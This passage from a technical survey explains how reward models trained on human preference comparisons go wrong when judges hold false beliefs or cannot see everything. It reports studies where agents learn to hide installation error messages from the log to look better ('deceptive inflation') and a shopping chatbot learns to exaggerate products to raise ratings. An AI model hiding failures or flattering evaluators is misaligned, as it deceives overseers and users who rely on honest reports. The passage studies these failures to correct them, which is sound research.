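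A learner that assumes partial returns infers that stepping onto the route is worth 5.4 in itself. A learner that assumes advantages and knows the real odds makes the familiar mistake of valuing the goal at 10.8. Either inference would lead an assistant to take the route. A learner that assumes bootstrapped returns infers only that the judge expects a return of 5.4 from there on.

This last learner can then use a clip of the robot reaching the goal. The judge prefers this clip to the safe one 88% of the time, which corresponds to log odds of 2. Both clips end with the task finished, so the judge's expectations cancel out and the learner infers that the goal is worth 4 + 2 = 6. An assistant that knows the real odds then correctly takes the safe option.

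Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works in general under two main assumptions. The judge's preferences between complete futures must follow some reward function, and the judge must prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. The imagined future can involve false dynamics and a bad plan, as long as the judge imagines the same dynamics and plan after every clip and no clip affects the long-run average reward. Some pair of r and V then reproduces all the judge's preferences between clips, and in every such pair, r ranks complete futures as the judge does.

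This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the learner is given both the form of the judge's reasoning and the judge's reactions to outcomes. It can infer which fruit someone likes from their comparisons of clips of opened boxes, and what they expect to find in a closed box from their decision to pick it.

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid with two simulated judges who wanted a robot to reach the same corner. One judge wrongly believed that the grid wrapped around. The learner recovered the shared reward from either judge's choices, but it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons, a lot for 25 squares, to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when the judges' expectations varied more from square to square, and faster when the two clips being compared ended on the same square. The simulated judges chose exactly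 as the learner assumed, so the test doesn't show whether people choose this way.

If they choose differently, the method can fail. This table shows whether each learner finds the right reward with unlimited data and correct knowledge of the dynamics:

| How the judge really chooses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
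| By partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| By advantage, with true beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| By advantage, with false beliefs | Not always | Not always | Not always |
| By bootstrapped return, with any beliefs | Not always | Not always | Yes |

Assuming bootstrapped returns is the safest choice, but it doesn't help with a judge who grades actions by a false idea of what is best. If such a judge believes the grid wraps around, they approve of moving left at the left edge, so every learner infers a reward for pushing against the wall.

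The evidence about real judges doesn't settle which row applies. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that an advantage-based model and a model similar to the bootstrapped return both fitted a set of human preferences better than the partial return did. But the second model assumes that judges know the dynamics and expect optimal behavior after the clip, so the comparison doesn't test what happens when their expectations are false. *SP3O* (2026), which adds a value for the clip's last state and action, reports that most methods still use the partial return.

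### Expectations that turn into rewards

Using the partial return can be harmful even when the judge's expectations are correct. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove that a learner that ignores judges' expectations infers a reward equal to each state's value, plus a constant, if the judges compare single moves from the same state and care about what follows.

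Their example has three states. An agent earns nothing at a base. Suppose each attempt to leave succeeds one time in 15 and takes the agent to a stop, where it loses 1 per step. From there it can move on to a goal worth 20, which sends it back to the base. The best policy is to keep moving, which earns 1.1 per step on average.

A well-informed judge values being at the stop 16.8 more than being at the base, and being at the goal 18.9 more. If the learner mistakes these values for rewards, an agent that stays at the stop appears to earn 16.8 per step, compared with 2.1 for one that keeps moving. The trained agent therefore stays at the stop, where it actually earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

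Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern in an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb a ladder to get a key, but an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

### Judges who cannot see everything

In these examples, the judge is unsure only about what happens after the clip ends, and other clips can show that. Some facts, however, may never appear in any clip. For example, Lang and colleagues describe an agent that installs software and can hide error messages from the log, which is all the judge reads.

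Suppose an installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 10, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, a hidden failure is worth −6 and not trying is worth 0. When the log is blank, the judge thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the agent didn't try, so the judge values a blank log at −0.6. Reporting errors earns 2.5 on average, which the judge estimates correctly. Hiding them earns 2, but the judge thinks it earns 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 4.7. Training on this judge's choices would therefore teach the agent to hide errors.

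Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the agent looks better by making the judge overestimate it. In the opposite problem, overjustification, the agent sacrifices real value to keep the judge from underestimating it, for example by filling the log with details the judge would rather not read. They prove that if what happens fully determines what the judge sees, a policy that looks best without being best will do at least one of these, compared with an optimal policy that doesn't look best.

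A learner could avoid this by modeling what the judge believes. The log odds of preferring observation o to o′ then become

β × (E[G|o] − E[G|o′])

where E averages the return over what the judge thinks may have happened. If the learner knows those beliefs exactly, it can recover the returns up to a constant unless some other change to the reward would alter the returns but average out to zero in the judge's mind after every observation.

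The installation example allows such changes because a successful installation looks the same to the judge whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the judge considers the two cases equally likely, adding 100 to the value of one and subtracting 100 from the other changes none of the judge's choices. The learner could therefore settle on a reward that strongly favors suppressing errors, even with a perfect model of the judge. In the example with the overly detailed log, the judge's choices do determine the returns.

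Lang and colleagues also ran four small tests with a simulated judge. A learner that assumed the judge saw everything chose the wrong policy in all four, while one that was given the judge's beliefs chose the right policy in three. The researchers attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the judge's choices had left the reward ambiguous. In the fourth test, the same kind of ambiguity led the agent to keep hiding errors. Lang and colleagues also prove that, without such ambiguity, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

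But nobody could write down a judge's probability for every possible sequence of events, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes the judge's beliefs as a short list of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid and whether it has a security vulnerability.

Suppose a judge values valid code at 3 and a vulnerability at −5. Two pieces of code are both valid and vulnerable, but the judge notices the vulnerability in only one of them, and so scores that one −2 and the other 3. A learner that models the judge as noticing both must treat the difference as noise. If it is given the value of valid code, it averages the scores to 0.5 and infers that a vulnerability is worth −2.5. A learner that is told which vulnerability the judge missed infers the correct value of −5 and can also correct the mistaken score.

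If the judge had missed both vulnerabilities, even this learner could not tell how much the judge dislikes them, and a reward function that favors vulnerable code would fit the scores equally well. Lang and Forré show that the learner can infer the judge's values if every feature combination that really occurs is a weighted sum of combinations the judge perceives. The judge may therefore miss a problem often, but must notice it at least sometimes.

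The learner doesn't need the judge's exact list of features either. A richer model works if it can represent every combination of true values and feedback that the judge's model can, and if the feedback leaves it no ambiguity. Lang and Forré suggest building one from a language model's internal representations, perhaps with a prompt to think like a typical human evaluator, but they haven't tested this. The simulated judge would have to overlook what the real judge overlooks, but a capable model might represent a vulnerability internally while imitating someone who hadn't noticed it.

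### Trusting suspect judgments less

A simpler approach is to identify judgments that are probably biased and give them less weight. Ghosal and colleagues fitted β to a whole person or type of feedback, while *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, from May 2026, gives each comparison its own β:

β = 1/(1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the judge's chosen response reflects a cognitive bias. The constant θ sets the value of D around which β falls, and k sets how steeply it falls. On the larger of the study's two datasets, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so β drops from 0.95 when D is 0.3 to 0.05 when D is 0.5. The learner therefore relies on most comparisons almost completely or hardly at all.

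The datasets contain questions designed to trigger biases. In one famous example, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and tend to think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. The researchers paired an unbiased answer to each question with a biased one and simulated judges who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. They trained a reward model on these choices, used it to train a language model, and measured how often that model gave the unbiased answer to new questions.

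After training with the new method, the model gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time on CogBias, the larger dataset, which has about 29,000 questions. The rate was 42.4% before training and only about 1.7% after training with a fixed β (0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1) or a random one. On BRU, which has 205 questions, the new method scored 49.2% and the baselines scored 9% to 10%. With only 21 test questions, the improvement over the untrained model on BRU was not significant.

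A fixed β fails because it can't change which answer wins. If three biased votes favor one answer and one unbiased vote favors the other, the fitted log odds are 1.1 in favor of the biased answer, whatever β is. If β is instead 0.95 for the unbiased vote and 0.05 for each biased one, the same training objective puts the unbiased answer ahead by about 2.5 units of reward.

For the same reason, β has to depend on the judge's answer and not just on the question. Lowering β for every judgment on questions likely to trigger a bias gave a BRU score of 9.4%, no better than the baseline. Using only the bias estimate for the chosen answer gave a score of 54.6%.

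These are large gains, but they come from the minority of judges who weren't biased. If every judge had preferred the biased answer to the Linda question, a low β would have weakened the evidence for that answer without adding any for the other. As with the closed boxes of fruit, ignoring suspect choices prevents a false conclusion but doesn't reveal the real preference. To infer that preference, the learner would need to model how the mistake changes the choice, as Lang and colleagues do for a judge's beliefs.

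Much of the improvement also comes from the language model that detects bias. Each pair contains one biased answer and one unbiased answer, so identifying the biased one is enough to tell which should win. On held-out CogBias pairs, the detector gave the biased answer the higher score 82.2% of the time. A learner could have ignored the judges and preferred whichever answer the detector rated less biased, but the study didn't test this method. The trained model improved on the baseline by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the detector recognized more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four types where the detector's accuracy was below 55%.

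The detector also needed human help to decide what counts as a bias. The researchers used 20 labeled examples of each type in CogBias to find cases where its scores were backwards, and reversed those scores. Such labels are easy to defend for the Linda question, which has a correct answer, but harder to defend when a judge prefers a reassuring answer to a blunt one, which may be a bias or a real preference. The researchers acknowledge that overriding what people say they prefer risks paternalism.

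### Asking again after the outcome

Another way to find out what judges would prefer without a false belief is to correct the belief and ask them again. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with shopping chatbots. One chatbot was trained on ratings that simulated users gave right after a conversation, and another on ratings given after the users saw a simulated outcome of their decision, such as whether the product had the feature they needed.

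They then tested the chatbots with 200 people, each of whom had a specific requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. People rated the first chatbot 3.74 out of 5 right after using it, but only 2.65 once they knew whether their purchase met the requirement. The second chatbot's ratings were 3.69 and 3.71. Buyers regretted 64% of their purchases with the first chatbot and 23% with the second.

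The first chatbot's mistakes came partly from its training. It had learned to exaggerate a product's good points because this raised the ratings. A learner that modeled users' beliefs as fixed would have missed this, since the chatbot was changing those beliefs.

Showing a judge the outcomes corrects false beliefs about consequences, as long as the outcomes are realistic and the judge sees them before answering. It wouldn't help someone who gets the Linda question wrong, because that person already has all the relevant facts.
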